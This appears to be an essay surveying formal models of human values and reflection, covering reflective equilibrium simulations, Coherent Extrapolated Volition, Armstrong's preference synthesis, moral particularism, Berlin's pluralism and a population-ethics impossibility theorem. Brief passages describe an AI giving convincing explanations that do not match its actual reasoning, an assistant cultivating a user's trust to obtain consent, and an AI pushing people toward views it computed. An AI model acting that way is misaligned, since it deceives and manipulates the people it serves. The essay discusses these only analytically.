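Philosophers used this method for decades without saying exactly how to balance judgements against principles. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned it into a formal model that a computer can run. A person's state consists of a set of commitments, which are the sentences she accepts, and a theory, which is a consistent set of principles. Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, gives a small example with four sentences:

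- **Judge:** A judge must not have an innocent person executed to stop rioters from killing five hostages.
- **Switch:** A bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five.
- **Bridge:** A bystander must not push a man in front of the trolley to save five workmen.
- **Principle:** People must let five die if saving them requires killing one.

Principle implies Judge and Bridge, and it contradicts Switch. Suppose a student starts out believing Judge, Switch and Bridge. The model scores her state in three ways, where n is the number of sentences, not counting their negations:

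fit = 1 − (penalties / n)²

simplicity = 1 − ((principles − 1) / implications)²

faithfulness = 1 − (starting judgements lost / n)²

For fit, each commitment that her theory contradicts or fails to imply costs 1, and each implication that she has not yet accepted costs 0.3. A theory's implications include its own principles. With Freivogel's weights, her total score is

0.55 × fit + 0.35 × simplicity + 0.10 × faithfulness

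She first chooses the theory with the best total, keeping her commitments fixed. Principle contradicts Switch, and she has not yet accepted Principle itself, so the penalties for adopting it add up to 1.3. Her fit is then about 0.89, and her total is 0.94. She could instead treat Judge, Switch and Bridge as three separate principles. They fit almost perfectly, but their simplicity is only 0.75 and the total is 0.91, so she adopts Principle.

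Then she keeps the theory and adjusts her commitments. If she accepts Principle but keeps Switch, her total is 0.97. If she gives up Switch and accepts its negation, she loses a little faithfulness but gains perfect fit, and her total is 0.99. So she concludes that the bystander must not divert the trolley. No further change would raise her total, so she stops.

She could reasonably object to this result. Many people are more confident that the bystander may divert the trolley than they are in any principle, but the model counts all judgements equally. She might also want to look for a subtler principle, perhaps one that distinguishes killing someone as a means from killing them as a side effect, but the list of sentences is fixed at the start. Beisbart and colleagues say it would be easy to add different strengths of commitment. Adding a new principle is harder because somebody has to think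 of it.

The result also depends on the weights. Once the student has adopted Principle, she gives up Switch only because fit counts for more than faithfulness. If faithfulness counted for more, she would keep believing Switch even though her theory contradicts it. Beisbart and colleagues leave open whether reflective equilibrium requires particular weights, whether the right weights depend on the topic, or whether people may choose their own. So whether the method is too conservative, as critics complain, depends on weights that nobody has settled.

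### Whether reflection converges

Beisbart and colleagues prove that the process always stops, because each change raises the score and there are only finitely many states. But it need not stop at the best state, because a person adjusts her theory and commitments separately, and might reach a higher score by changing both together. The process reached a state with the highest possible score in 95% of 500 simulations with random starting commitments, and in 88% of another 500, which varied the weights.

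More than one state can tie for best. In one example, someone starts with five judgements. One simple theory implies three of them, and a rival theory that contradicts it also implies three. Whichever she adopts, she has to give up two of her judgements, and both results get the same score. The computer breaks the tie at random.

Freivogel ran the model on 26,000 random starting points. He counted only results that had the highest possible score and in which the commitments matched the theory's implications exactly. Just over half of the starting points, 13,621, led to at least one such result. Of those, 10,440 (77%) led to only one. He also compared pairs of imaginary people who faced the same questions but started with different judgements. In 2,444 pairs, each person had a single possible result, and in 648 of those pairs (27%) both people had the same one.

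A person who repeats the process will usually get the same answer, but two people usually won't agree. The process does bring them closer. Among pairs who both reached a result, 7% started with judgements that could be combined without contradiction, and 31% ended with compatible results. Part of this increase comes from removing inconsistencies within each person's own judgements, because a pair counted as incompatible if either person's judgements were inconsistent.

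Critics sometimes say that reflective equilibrium could justify anything. Freivogel tested this by trying every possible set of starting commitments on 30 different sets of connections between seven sentences. Typically, about 870 starting points led to only 22 different results, so the process ruled out many combinations of opinions. But for every sentence, at least one result included it and at least one included its negation, so reflection didn't settle any single question for everyone.

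These percentages describe artificial problems, so we should not expect them to hold for people. Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, found that the results depend so heavily on the weights and the number of sentences that they could draw no general conclusion about how well the model performs. Freivogel's simulations also leave out communication between people. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, built a separate model of a community and found it surprisingly hard to get its members to agree on a small number of equilibria, even though each member reached one.

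### When the order of thinking matters

In the model, a person chooses a theory by comparing every possible theory, then chooses her commitments by comparing every possible set. A real person can't do that, because even a hundred sentences, each of which she can accept, reject or leave open, give 3¹⁰⁰ possible sets of commitments, a number with 48 digits. She has to consider her judgements a few at a time, and the order may affect which theory and commitments she settles on.

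Suppose a trainee doctor is thinking about three judgements:

- **A:** Patients may refuse any treatment.
- **B:** Doctors must always do whatever keeps a patient alive longest.
- **C:** Doctors should stop treatments that only prolong suffering.

Suppose a person holds three judgements, A, B and C. B conflicts with both A and C, but A and C are compatible. She considers the judgements one by one and keeps each one that is compatible with those she has already kept. In the order A, B, C, she keeps A, rejects B because it conflicts with A, and keeps C. In the order B, A, C, she keeps B and rejects the other two. Four of the six possible orders lead to A and C, and two lead to B alone.

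She has made no logical mistake either way, and both results are stable. If she holds A and C, she can't add B without contradicting herself, and if she holds B, she can't add either of the others. Each result will also look right to her once she has reached it.

We could stop the order from affecting the result by telling her to keep as many judgements as possible, which always gives A and C. But that assumes the three judgements matter equally. If she is much more confident of B than of the other two, it seems wrong to give up B just to keep them. We could add up her confidence instead, counting B as 3 and the others as 1 each, so that she keeps B whatever the order. But then we need to know how confident she is, and her confidence may depend on which judgement she considered first. Someone who has spent a year defending B is likely to feel surer of it.

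Freivogel notes that the philosophers Daniel Bonevac and Tristram McPherson have both argued that the result of real reflection depends on the path it takes. The formal model mostly avoids this problem by comparing everything at once, so only random tie-breaks can lead the same person to different results. The model therefore defines the best result well, but it is a poor guide to where a person's actual thinking will lead.

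### Two proposals for machines

Some researchers have proposed that an advanced AI should work out what people would want on reflection and act on that. Any such system needs a policy for cases in which reflection could lead to different conclusions.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) wanted a superintelligent machine to be guided by what humanity would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. His simplest example is Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so Fred's volition is for box B.

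A harder case involves Fred's desires about his desires. Fred decides to kill Steve because he hates him, but says it is because Steve hurts people. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If this hope would grow stronger over the years, and a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. This improves on letting Fred's desires about his desires override his other desires, because it also considers how they would develop, but somebody still has to decide which developments count as growth.

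Yudkowsky describes three ways an extrapolation can be untrustworthy. Spread is how unpredictable the result is. Muddle is how much the person contradicts himself, as when he would complain if he got a banana and complain if he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to him as he is now. The greater these are, the less the machine should do. They also weaken the case for promoting something more than they weaken the case for preventing something. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. The machine shouldn't fill the world with cheesecake, but it should probably stop people from destroying the cheesecake that already exists.

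The machine should leave people's options open where the future depends on decisions they have not yet made. If their wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, it should call a programmer or shut down safely. That is sensible when it's possible to wait, but the trainee doctor can't always do so, because a patient who is refusing treatment goes untreated in the meantime.

Different definitions of volition may also lead to different final definitions, each supported by the volition it defines. The machine could look for one that stands out as best. If there isn't one, Yudkowsky is content with any of them, as long as we end up in "a Nice Place to Live". But to apply that condition, we would need a standard for a good place to live other than what each definition recommends. Yudkowsky called parts of the essay obsolete in the essay itself, and no longer thought all its rules about agreement belonged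 in the machine's starting design.

Stuart Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't reveal what someone wants. In 2019 Armstrong proposed a different method, which starts with partial preferences. These are simple comparisons that people make in their own mental picture of a situation, such as wishing they were rich instead of poor. Each has a weight, and people's preferences about their own preferences, such as wanting to be more generous, raise or lower the weights of others. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* describes the method as a program that sorts the preferences by level and combines them from the top down into a single utility function, updating its procedure after each level.

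Higher-order preferences, meaning preferences about other preferences, don't automatically take priority in this method. For example, a vague wish to be more consistent need not override a deep love for a particular person. This partly answers Watson's objection, although the method still gives higher-order preferences a special role by using them to adjust the rest.

An earlier post by Armstrong, *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, works through some of the details using the example of a man who likes bacon but also wants to be slim. Suppose he also wants to stop worrying about his weight. That wish can reduce his desire to be slim to zero, but it can't turn it into a desire to be fat. The man has never thought about liposuction. He will oppose it if he first hears of it as a way for lazy people to cheat, but he won't mind it if he first hears of it as an efficient solution.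 Armstrong would average over the ways the man's opinion might develop, leaving out those in which the AI has manipulated him. Armstrong admits that this exclusion is vital and not yet fully defined.

The same post deals with values that endorse or oppose each other by going through them in every possible order and averaging the results. In each order, a value's adjusted weight is its original weight plus or minus the influence of the values before it, and never less than zero. We can apply this to the trainee doctor. Suppose A, B and C each start with a weight of 1, and each conflict subtracts the full weight of whichever judgement came first. In the order A, B, C, the adjusted weights are 1, 0 and 1. In the order B, A, C, A and C both drop to 0 and B stays at 1. Averaged over all six orders, the weights are

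A = 4/6, B = 2/6, C = 4/6

The answer no longer depends on the order of her reflection, but it describes a doctor who gives some weight to all three judgements, and no order would make her into that doctor. Armstrong notices a similar problem. If someone will end up either strongly for or strongly against something, an AI that uses the average will serve values that the person never holds. The person might reasonably want the AI to agree with whichever view they reach, but that would give the AI a reason to push them towards the view it had computed.

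People may also reject a utility function simply because a machine has told them it is theirs. Armstrong isn't sure how to resolve this. If someone would object equally to any answer, the objection doesn't help to choose between answers, so a designer might ignore it. But the designer would then be overriding one of the person's preferences to finish the calculation.

### Many candidate selves

Yudkowsky and Armstrong both have to choose a procedure, and Carlsmith argues that there may be no fact about which one is right. If a person had a complete utility function written in her brain, we could check that a procedure improved her knowledge without changing that function. But people's values are too tangled for that. The procedure is supposed to determine what they value, so we can't choose it by checking whether it gets their values right.

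Full information, though the obvious candidate, is not enough to define ideal reflection. Someone who knew every fact about the world would still have to decide how to weigh kindness against honesty, or a simple theory against a strong intuition. She may also change in different ways depending on how she learns the facts. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist may think of the novel as brainwashing before she reads it, but afterwards she will think she has seen the truth. To decide whether ideal reflection includes reading the novel, we need a view about which of her attitudes to trust.

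We could use whatever kind of reflection the person now endorses, but she may be torn about that too, or give different answers depending on what she has recently eaten or read. And if her present opinion about reflection can't be wrong, she can never discover that she chose a bad method. In practice, people do sometimes abandon a method because it would make them give up something they love.

The last possibility is to use the method she would endorse after ideal reflection. This is circular, because we need to know what ideal reflection is before we can find out what she would endorse after it. Carlsmith compares it to holding a vote on voting systems using the best voting system. Requiring that people endorse a method after going through it rules out little, since successful brainwashing can leave people grateful for it. Adding more checks doesn't help either. If ten copies of her spend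 a thousand years checking each step, we can still ask why we shouldn't use a hundred copies, or who will check the copies' work.

There may therefore be many reflective versions of one person, with different values and equally good claims to speak for her. Reflection would still be useful when nearly all of them agree, because it then doesn't matter much which one has authority. Carlsmith points out that hardly any of his plausible future selves would want to spend their lives eating bricks or torturing cats, so he can be confident that those would be mistakes for him.

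When processes of reflection disagree, Carlsmith thinks the person has to choose which one to trust. A friend of his was distressed that his ideal self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith replies that the friend isn't bound by that self's values. Even if he would become like Voldemort under certain conditions, he can decide how to respond to that fact. On this view, a person may listen to her imagined selves as advisors or ignore them, and she creates part of what she values by choosing.

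This seems to describe the friend's situation better than saying he must obey Voldemort. But the choice can look arbitrary, and Carlsmith admits he can't fully explain why it isn't. The person also makes it with whatever attitudes her life so far has given her. A commenter on the essay suggests making the choice in small steps, with each improved self choosing the next improvement. People would probably trust that more easily than a leap to galaxy Joe, and Carlsmith agrees that the approach is reasonable. But small steps can also lead in different directions, as they did for the trainee doctor.

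She is at least better off if she knows this. Suppose she holds B, and learns that she would have held A and C if she had met them first. She might remember that B came first only because of how her medical school arranged its lectures, and decide that the order of her lectures shouldn't determine how she treats dying patients. Or she might consider the other two as carefully as she can and find that B still seems right to her. Either way, she has a reason for her choice. To predict it, a modeller would need to know how much it bothers her that her principles depend on the order of her lectures, and she may never have thought about that.

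## Arguments that no formal account can succeed

A modeller who can't predict what the trainee doctor will decide may only need to know more about her. Some philosophers think knowing more would not help, because nobody can express human values as rules or numbers. How much their arguments rule out depends on whether the modeller wants a fixed ranking of values, a fixed rule for how values change, a model open to revision, or only a description.

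### What a kind person sees

McDowell's *Virtue and Reason* (1979) argues that nobody fully has one virtue without having them all. A kind person reliably notices when a situation calls for kindness, and needs no further motive to act. McDowell treats this as a sort of perception, and it has to take in more than people's feelings. Suppose a manager wants to promote one employee to spare his feelings, but another has a right to the promotion. If the right matters more here, a truly kind manager can see that, so her kindness already includes a sense of fairness. A modeller therefore couldn't formalise kindness first and add fairness later.

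The argument against rules runs:

1. If a set of rules captured someone's moral outlook, we could deduce what she thinks right in each case from the rules and the facts.
2. However carefully she writes the rules, she will eventually meet a case in which applying them mechanically seems wrong to her.
3. This need not be because she has changed her mind.
4. So the rules never captured her outlook.

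McDowell argues that moral judgement can be consistent even if nobody can state a rule behind it. He expects resistance from people who think acting consistently means following a rule somebody could state, and he answers with an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A man told to keep adding 2 writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1000, then continues with 1004 and 1008, and can't see that he has done anything different. Nothing he wrote or said before 1000 ruled this out. So when we trust people to go on correctly, it isn't because we have detected a mechanism inside them that guarantees they will.

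This shows at most that consistency doesn't require a stateable rule. It can't show that kindness has no rule, because the same argument applies to adding 2, which is easy to formalise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) similarly argues that philosophers who follow Kant would have no reason to worry if their moral principles turned out to have the same standing as a basic law of logic. The argument therefore depends on the second step, which McDowell supports mainly by saying that the alternative should look implausible to anyone without a prejudice in its favour.

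The second step matches most people's experience of writing rules. If it is sound, nobody can write out a complete fixed ranking, or a complete rule of change, from general principles. But it doesn't count against a model open to revision, because the model's makers expect to meet cases like these. The philosophers Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge also point out that people can just see that a sentence is ungrammatical, although grammar may follow rules they couldn't state. Similarly, people may be able to see what kindness requires even if it follows rules they couldn't state.

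McDowell has a separate objection to weighing reasons. Suppose a soldier stays at her post under fire. If she feels a strong pull to run and overcomes it, McDowell would say she has self-control but not courage. For a courageous soldier, the danger is "silenced", meaning that in this situation it is no reason to leave at all. A weighted sum that always gives danger the same weight would miss this difference. Dietrich and List's model could represent the difference, because danger could drop out of the set of properties that motivate her. But the modeller would still have to specify when danger drops out, and McDowell's second step implies that no list of conditions will be complete.

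### Reasons that change direction

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy argues that a feature that counts in favour of one act can count against another. *Moral Particularism and the Role of Imaginary Cases* (Jackson, 2016) describes two of his examples. Having borrowed a book is normally a reason to return it, but not if you learn the book is stolen. And when a man can't get a pin out of his daughter's heel without hurting her, the pain doesn't count against taking it out. In another example, the fact that a remark is funny can be a reason to make it, a reason not to, or no reason at all. Dancy's view, called particularism, is that moral thought doesn't depend on principles.

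McKeever and Ridge reply that the variation may itself follow a principle. Let F be 1 if a remark is funny and 0 if it isn't. Let A be 1 if the listeners would enjoy a joke, 0 if they wouldn't care, and −1 if they are in mourning. The score

F × A

then counts humour in favour, ignores it or counts it against, and the rule never changes. Kant, on McKeever and Ridge's reading, held a view with this structure. Someone's happiness counts in favour of an act when its pursuit is consistent with the moral law, and counts for nothing otherwise.

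Dancy answers that if reasons behave this way, any principles that happened to be true would be "cosmic accidents". McKeever and Ridge think this depends on what goodness is. If being good is the same as being a pleasure without malice, it is no accident that pleasure counts only when it isn't malicious. This dispute matters less to someone describing one person's values. If F × A predicts which jokes a woman thinks she should tell, it is useful even if it holds by accident, though the modeller then has less reason to trust it in a new setting.

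Dancy's examples therefore refute only models that give each feature a fixed weight whatever else is true. To challenge fixed rankings in general, particularists must also claim that no finite rule specifies how reasons combine into a verdict. The philosopher Selim Berker argues that this claim would undermine their position. To say that humour counts in favour of a remark normally means that it pushes the verdict in that direction, but it is hard to explain what "pushes" means if nothing general connects reasons to verdicts.

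Richard Holton thinks that for every moral truth there is a principle that explains it, but that no finite set of principles explains them all. On this view, "lying is wrong" has an unstated clause, "and that's it", meaning that no further principle overrides it given the facts. A modeller who accepted this would never have a complete list of principles, but could always add to it.

### Whether a concept needs a pattern

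Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue against particularism from the way people learn moral words. In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, they describe someone who learns that an act broke a promise and judges it wrong. Then she learns that it was necessary to save a life, and judges it right. Later she learns that many more people died as a result, and judges it wrong again. Each time, she changes her judgement because she has learned a plain fact. She also learned the word "right" from a limited number of examples and can now apply it to acts she has never come across. Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that she could not do this if right acts had no pattern in common.

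McDowell replies that the pattern may be visible only to people who share the relevant concerns. An outsider with a list of every act that people call courageous might see no similarity between refusing to name a friend under interrogation and admitting a mistake to a patient's family until he understood what people admire in both. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes two versions of this claim. The weaker version is that no descriptive pattern is part of the meaning of "courageous", though somebody might still discover one. The stronger version is that there is no pattern to discover, and settling whether that is true would take more than thinking about the concept.

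Both sides accept that some pattern exists in a trivial sense. If one act is right and another isn't, they must also differ in some other way, so a list of every possible situation with the correct verdict beside it would be a true generalisation. Neither side counts such a list as a principle, because it would be enormously long and full of irrelevant detail, and it would explain nothing. A "rule of change" that merely lists someone's values on each day of her life would explain nothing either.

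In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that a complete utility function is impossible to write. A shopper might judge a product by 24 criteria, including price, safety, beauty and the effort of getting it, and would have to score each one and decide how they interact. Even if each criterion could only be met or unmet, there would be about 16.8 million combinations. People also rely on many criteria they aren't aware of and so can't list. But Heylighen adds that language models absorb human values from their training text without anyone listing them.

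A procedure can compute each score when it is needed, so the number of combinations is a problem only for a table that lists them all. The unnoticed criteria are a better objection, but to values that people write out by hand. A trained language model is a finite mathematical object, so if it can apply "courageous" to new cases about as well as people do, some finite procedure sorts those cases. Jackson, Pettit and Smith would then be right that there is a pattern, though McDowell could still be right that nobody can state it in a few principles. A stranger could use such a model to predict what someone would call courageous, but couldn't learn the reasons by reading its billions of numbers.

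### Berlin and the missing common measure

According to *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026), Isaiah Berlin held that values such as liberty, equality, mercy and loyalty have no common measure. This is meant as a fact about the values, not about our ignorance, so the objection doesn't depend on how hard values are to write down. On this view, people who disagree about how to weigh liberty against equality have no correct weights to find. Whatever they choose, they will sometimes sacrifice something important.

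*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* gives the example of someone who has to choose between staying in a democracy, where she risks severe poverty, and moving to a country where she would be materially secure but have no political freedom. Spizzirri argues that if Berlin is right, no consistent utility function can represent human values completely, because a utility function ranks all outcomes in a single order.

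That conclusion also requires that the woman has no settled priority between freedom and material security, which is true of many people but not all. Suppose she always chooses the freer country, and considers security only when two countries are equally free. She can then rank every country without a rate of exchange between freedom and security. So the lack of a common measure does not by itself prevent a complete ranking.

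With the extra premise, Berlin's argument rules out representing values by a single complete ranking, and therefore by a single utility function. It doesn't rule out representing them by a set of utility functions, which can leave some pairs of options unranked, or by a rule for how such a set changes. Spizzirri replies that methods like these only postpone the problem. A system that moderates online content can keep freedom of expression, safety, cultural sensitivity and accuracy separate, but eventually it has to publish a post or take it down. It must then use a hidden weighting, choose arbitrarily or ask a human.

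All of that is true, but people are in the same position. The graduate who couldn't rank law and music still had to take one of the jobs, and a model that permits either describes her correctly. If the model is meant to determine which job she ought to take, leaving both options open is a defect, but on Berlin's view no such answer exists.

Replacing preferences with another target doesn't help here. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes that AI systems should follow norms suited to their social roles, such as that of an assistant. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* objects that those norms can lack a common measure too. A defence lawyer's duties to her client and to the court both come from her role, and the role may not determine which matters more.

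### An impossibility theorem about populations

Some conflicts between values are provable contradictions. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, takes results from population ethics, which asks how good it is for different numbers of people to exist at different levels of well-being, and applies them to the objectives of AI systems. One theorem, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, concerns four conditions that each seem hard to deny. In plain words, and other things being equal, they are:

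- **Quality.** Some population in which everyone has an equally excellent life is at least as good as any population, however large, of people whose lives are barely worth living.
- **Inequality aversion.** Take a well-off group and add a worse-off group. If the worse-off group is large enough, it would be at least as good for everyone to share one level in between, even if that level is only slightly above the lower one.
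- **Equal dominance.** If two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than anyone in the second, the first is better.
- **Addition.** Making everyone who exists better off, and adding extra people whose lives are worth living, doesn't make things worse.

We can see the conflict by giving each level of well-being a number. Suppose a million people at level 100 is the kind of population Quality describes, and that lives at levels 1, 2 and 3 are all barely worth living.

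| Population | Who is in it |
|---|---|
| P | A million people at 100 |
| Q | The same million at 101, plus a huge number at 1 |
| R | As many people as in Q, all at 2 |
| S | As many people as in Q, all at 3 |

Addition makes Q at least as good as P. If the added group is large enough, inequality aversion makes R at least as good as Q. Equal dominance makes S better than R. But Quality makes P at least as good as S. Putting these together,

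P ≽ S ≻ R ≽ Q ≽ P

so P is better than itself, which is impossible. No transitive ranking can meet all four conditions.

Eckersley considers several ways out. One is to give up a condition, and some philosophers do accept that a vast population of lives barely worth living would be better than P, but Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build that answer into a powerful system while people disagree so much. Training the system on human judgements doesn't avoid the problem if it still learns a complete ranking. The problem also arises in practice, because the same theorems apply to measures that officials already use, such as years of life weighted by their quality.

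Eckersley's own proposal is to let the objective be uncertain. One version leaves some pairs of populations unranked. Leaving only one pair unranked isn't enough. If we drop only the comparison between P and S, the other three still imply that S is better than P. We therefore have to drop at least two of the four comparisons, such as those between P and S and between Q and R.

In the other version, the system has degrees of confidence in different complete rankings. It might be 70% confident that P is better than S. This doesn't satisfy all the conditions either, because each complete ranking breaks at least one of the four. At least one condition therefore has at least a 25% chance of being broken. Both versions replace a definite violation with uncertainty. That may be the honest response, but the system still needs a way to choose what to do when it is uncertain. Eckersley lists doing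 nothing, asking a human, choosing at random and looking for a clearly better option, and admits that none of them is ideal.

The theorem has been proved, so anyone who accepts transitivity has to accept its conclusion. It rules out any ranking, complete or not, that fully respects all four conditions, so a rule of change can't lead to one either. It doesn't show that people lack rankings, since someone who thinks only total well-being matters rejects Quality and can rank P, Q, R and S. Someone who finds all four conditions compelling has conflicting convictions, and a modeller can record all of them, as with the student's duties to his mother and to the Free French. Eckersley conjectures that similar theorems hold for most sets of competing aims, and researchers have proved some about fairness.

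### Spizzirri's combined argument

Spizzirri thinks that the difficulties are worse together than apart. The target is any AI system built to pursue a fixed formal statement of human values, and the argument has three premises:

1. Facts about what people choose never settle what anyone ought to choose.
2. Human values have no common measure.
3. Any fixed statement of values will come to misfit the world that the system using it helps to create.

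The first argument rests on the is–ought gap, which David Hume described in 1739. No set of purely factual premises implies a conclusion about what ought to be. To get from "most people keep their promises" to "people ought to keep their promises", we need another premise about what people ought to do. Spizzirri points out that believing in objective moral truths doesn't remove the difficulty, because we would still need a way to tell whether a system had found them.

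Spizzirri illustrates the gap between is and ought with a choice that could express a deep commitment, a whim or a misunderstanding. That example is closer to Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of inferring goals from behaviour. Hume's point would hold even if we knew everything about the person choosing, because we cannot derive what she should value from facts about what she does value. This is an objection to treating a fitted ranking of her values as authoritative, but not to using it as a description.

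The third premise extends the frame problem in AI. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes asked how a reasoning program could work out what an action changes and what it leaves unchanged. Spizzirri applies the problem to concepts. Suppose designers train a system to be transparent, meaning that it should explain its reasoning clearly. Later it becomes able to give clear, convincing explanations that don't match how it reached its answers. "Transparent" could now mean either clear or faithful, and the designers never said which because they hadn't needed to. Consent can become ambiguous in the same way if a user approves an action only because the assistant has spent months winning her trust.

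These are good examples, and they don't depend on the other premises. Spizzirri argues that the usual remedies undermine each other:

- Collecting more data might narrow the is–ought gap, but the data come from people whose values conflict.
- Keeping several objectives separate might respect that conflict, but the objectives change their meaning as the system operates.
- Collecting new data might keep up with the changes, but people express the new data in old concepts.

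The middle point is right, since a set of utility functions has no place for an aim that nobody has thought of. The other two seem weaker. Conflict in the data may reveal a gap in someone's preferences. People also notice when a concept splits in two. Spizzirri describes the two meanings of "transparent" in ordinary English, so a researcher could put the distinction in next month's questionnaire. A system might fail to interpret the answers, but only if its own concepts can't change.

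A single model could also adopt a remedy for each premise, because the remedies are compatible. It could describe what someone values without prescribing what she should value, leave gaps where her values have them, and let its makers revise its concepts. Spizzirri concedes that the argument proves only that the known remedies fail, not that every closed approach must.

Spizzirri objects to closed specifications, not to formal models as such, and distinguishes four things that can be fixed: the system's parameters, its objective, human oversight, and the concepts it uses to interpret values. A specification is closed if its objective and its concepts are both fixed. The argument is strong against a fixed ranking. It also counts against a fixed rule of change, though less clearly. Tomašev and colleagues let social conditions respond to what people valued, so a fixed rule can allow for some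 of the effects of its own use. But it can't supply a distinction that its designers never drew.

A model that people revise from time to time falls between a closed specification and an open one. Spizzirri says that retraining a system only replaces one snapshot of values with a newer one, because the system pursues a fixed target until the next revision. An open specification would stay continuously connected to the way people argue about values and change their minds. This seems too demanding for a model that describes a person, since a month-old description is usually still good. It is more reasonable for a powerful system that acts on its own, which could do a lot of damage in a month. Spizzirri accepts closed specifications for limited tools that people monitor.

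Nobody has yet built an open specification of this kind. Spizzirri grants that critics could call the idea a placeholder for a solution, and that any system for monitoring an open specification would itself be a specification that could become closed.

### What a ranking leaves out

The trouble with "transparent" arose because the word had more content than its definition. A ranking of outcomes contains none of that content. Suppose two nurses would both rather tell a patient the truth than comfort him with a lie. One cares about his dignity, and the other is afraid of being sued. Their rankings are the same until a patient asks not to hear his prognosis. The first nurse then keeps quiet, because she thinks respecting his dignity means respecting his wish. The second tells him anyway, to protect herself.

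"Dignity" and "courage" are thick concepts, which both describe and evaluate something, while "better" is a thin concept, which only evaluates. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, a preference is also thin, because it records that someone favours an option but not what she sees in it. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) adds that methods for training language models on people's preferences treat those preferences, and the unexamined values behind them, as uniform and unchanging. If this objection is sound, even a ranking that gets every preference right isn't a full account of anyone's values.

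More expressive mathematics can represent some of the values that simpler models leave out. An AI system's reward is usually a sum of scores, one for each step, that depend only on the situation and the action at that step. Such a sum can't easily represent the value of keeping a promise, because whether today's act keeps a promise depends on what the person said last week. Temporal logic can, because it includes statements such as "if she promises something, she later does it".

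*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* models a decision in three stages. First, a separate procedure for each value assesses the options. Next, another procedure combines these assessments where possible, leaving gaps elsewhere. Finally, the person acts on the result. For the woman choosing between two countries, one procedure would rank them by freedom and another by security, and the second stage might not produce an overall ranking. The procedures can be complicated. For instance, assessing whether an act is helpful would require estimating what somebody is trying to do, then judging whether the act brought them closer to doing it.

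Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, call for "thick models of value". They reject plain text as well as bare preferences. If an AI has the instruction "be helpful" and a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, it could give them, refuse, or explain the ideas without giving the answers. The instruction doesn't say how helpfulness relates to learning or honesty. Edelman and colleagues suggest four ways to add structure:

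- Limit what can count as a value, for example by excluding things that people want only as a means, like wealth.
- Require a link to real practice, so that a rule counts as a norm only if a community accepts it.
- Test whether a value serves people well from many points of view, as honesty tends to.
- Record when one value improves on others. Someone torn between honesty and tact may settle on respect for the person she is talking to, which explains when each should come first.

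Edelman and colleagues compare thick models of value to a grammar, which restricts what counts as a sentence without determining what people say. In one existing method, a language model interviews people about a hard case, such as how a chatbot should reply to a Christian girl considering an abortion. People describe what they would pay attention to in choosing a reply, such as whether the words are kind or supportive. The method treats these patterns of attention as their values, rather than slogans like "pro-life". Edelman and colleagues say that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

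The grammar is less neutral than the comparison suggests. A miser who loves money for its own sake has a value, even if an unattractive one, and a model that treats wealth only as a means would describe him wrongly. Edelman and colleagues want models that resist addictions and passing fads, which is sensible for a system that will act on people's values. But for describing people, it would be better to record the miser's love of money and mark it as something the designers would not act on.

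Thick models are partly formal. A program can check whether an entry has the right structure, follow the links between values, and apply a recorded priority. But their basic terms are still words that a person or a language model has to interpret, and every formal model has terms that need interpreting. For example, a ranking that puts Cardiff above Bangkok is no use to someone who has never heard of either. From a thick model, a stranger could learn that the first nurse looks for whether a patient is being treated with dignity, and that she puts this ahead of comforting the patient. To predict what she would do on the ward, the stranger would still have to be able to recognise an indignity.
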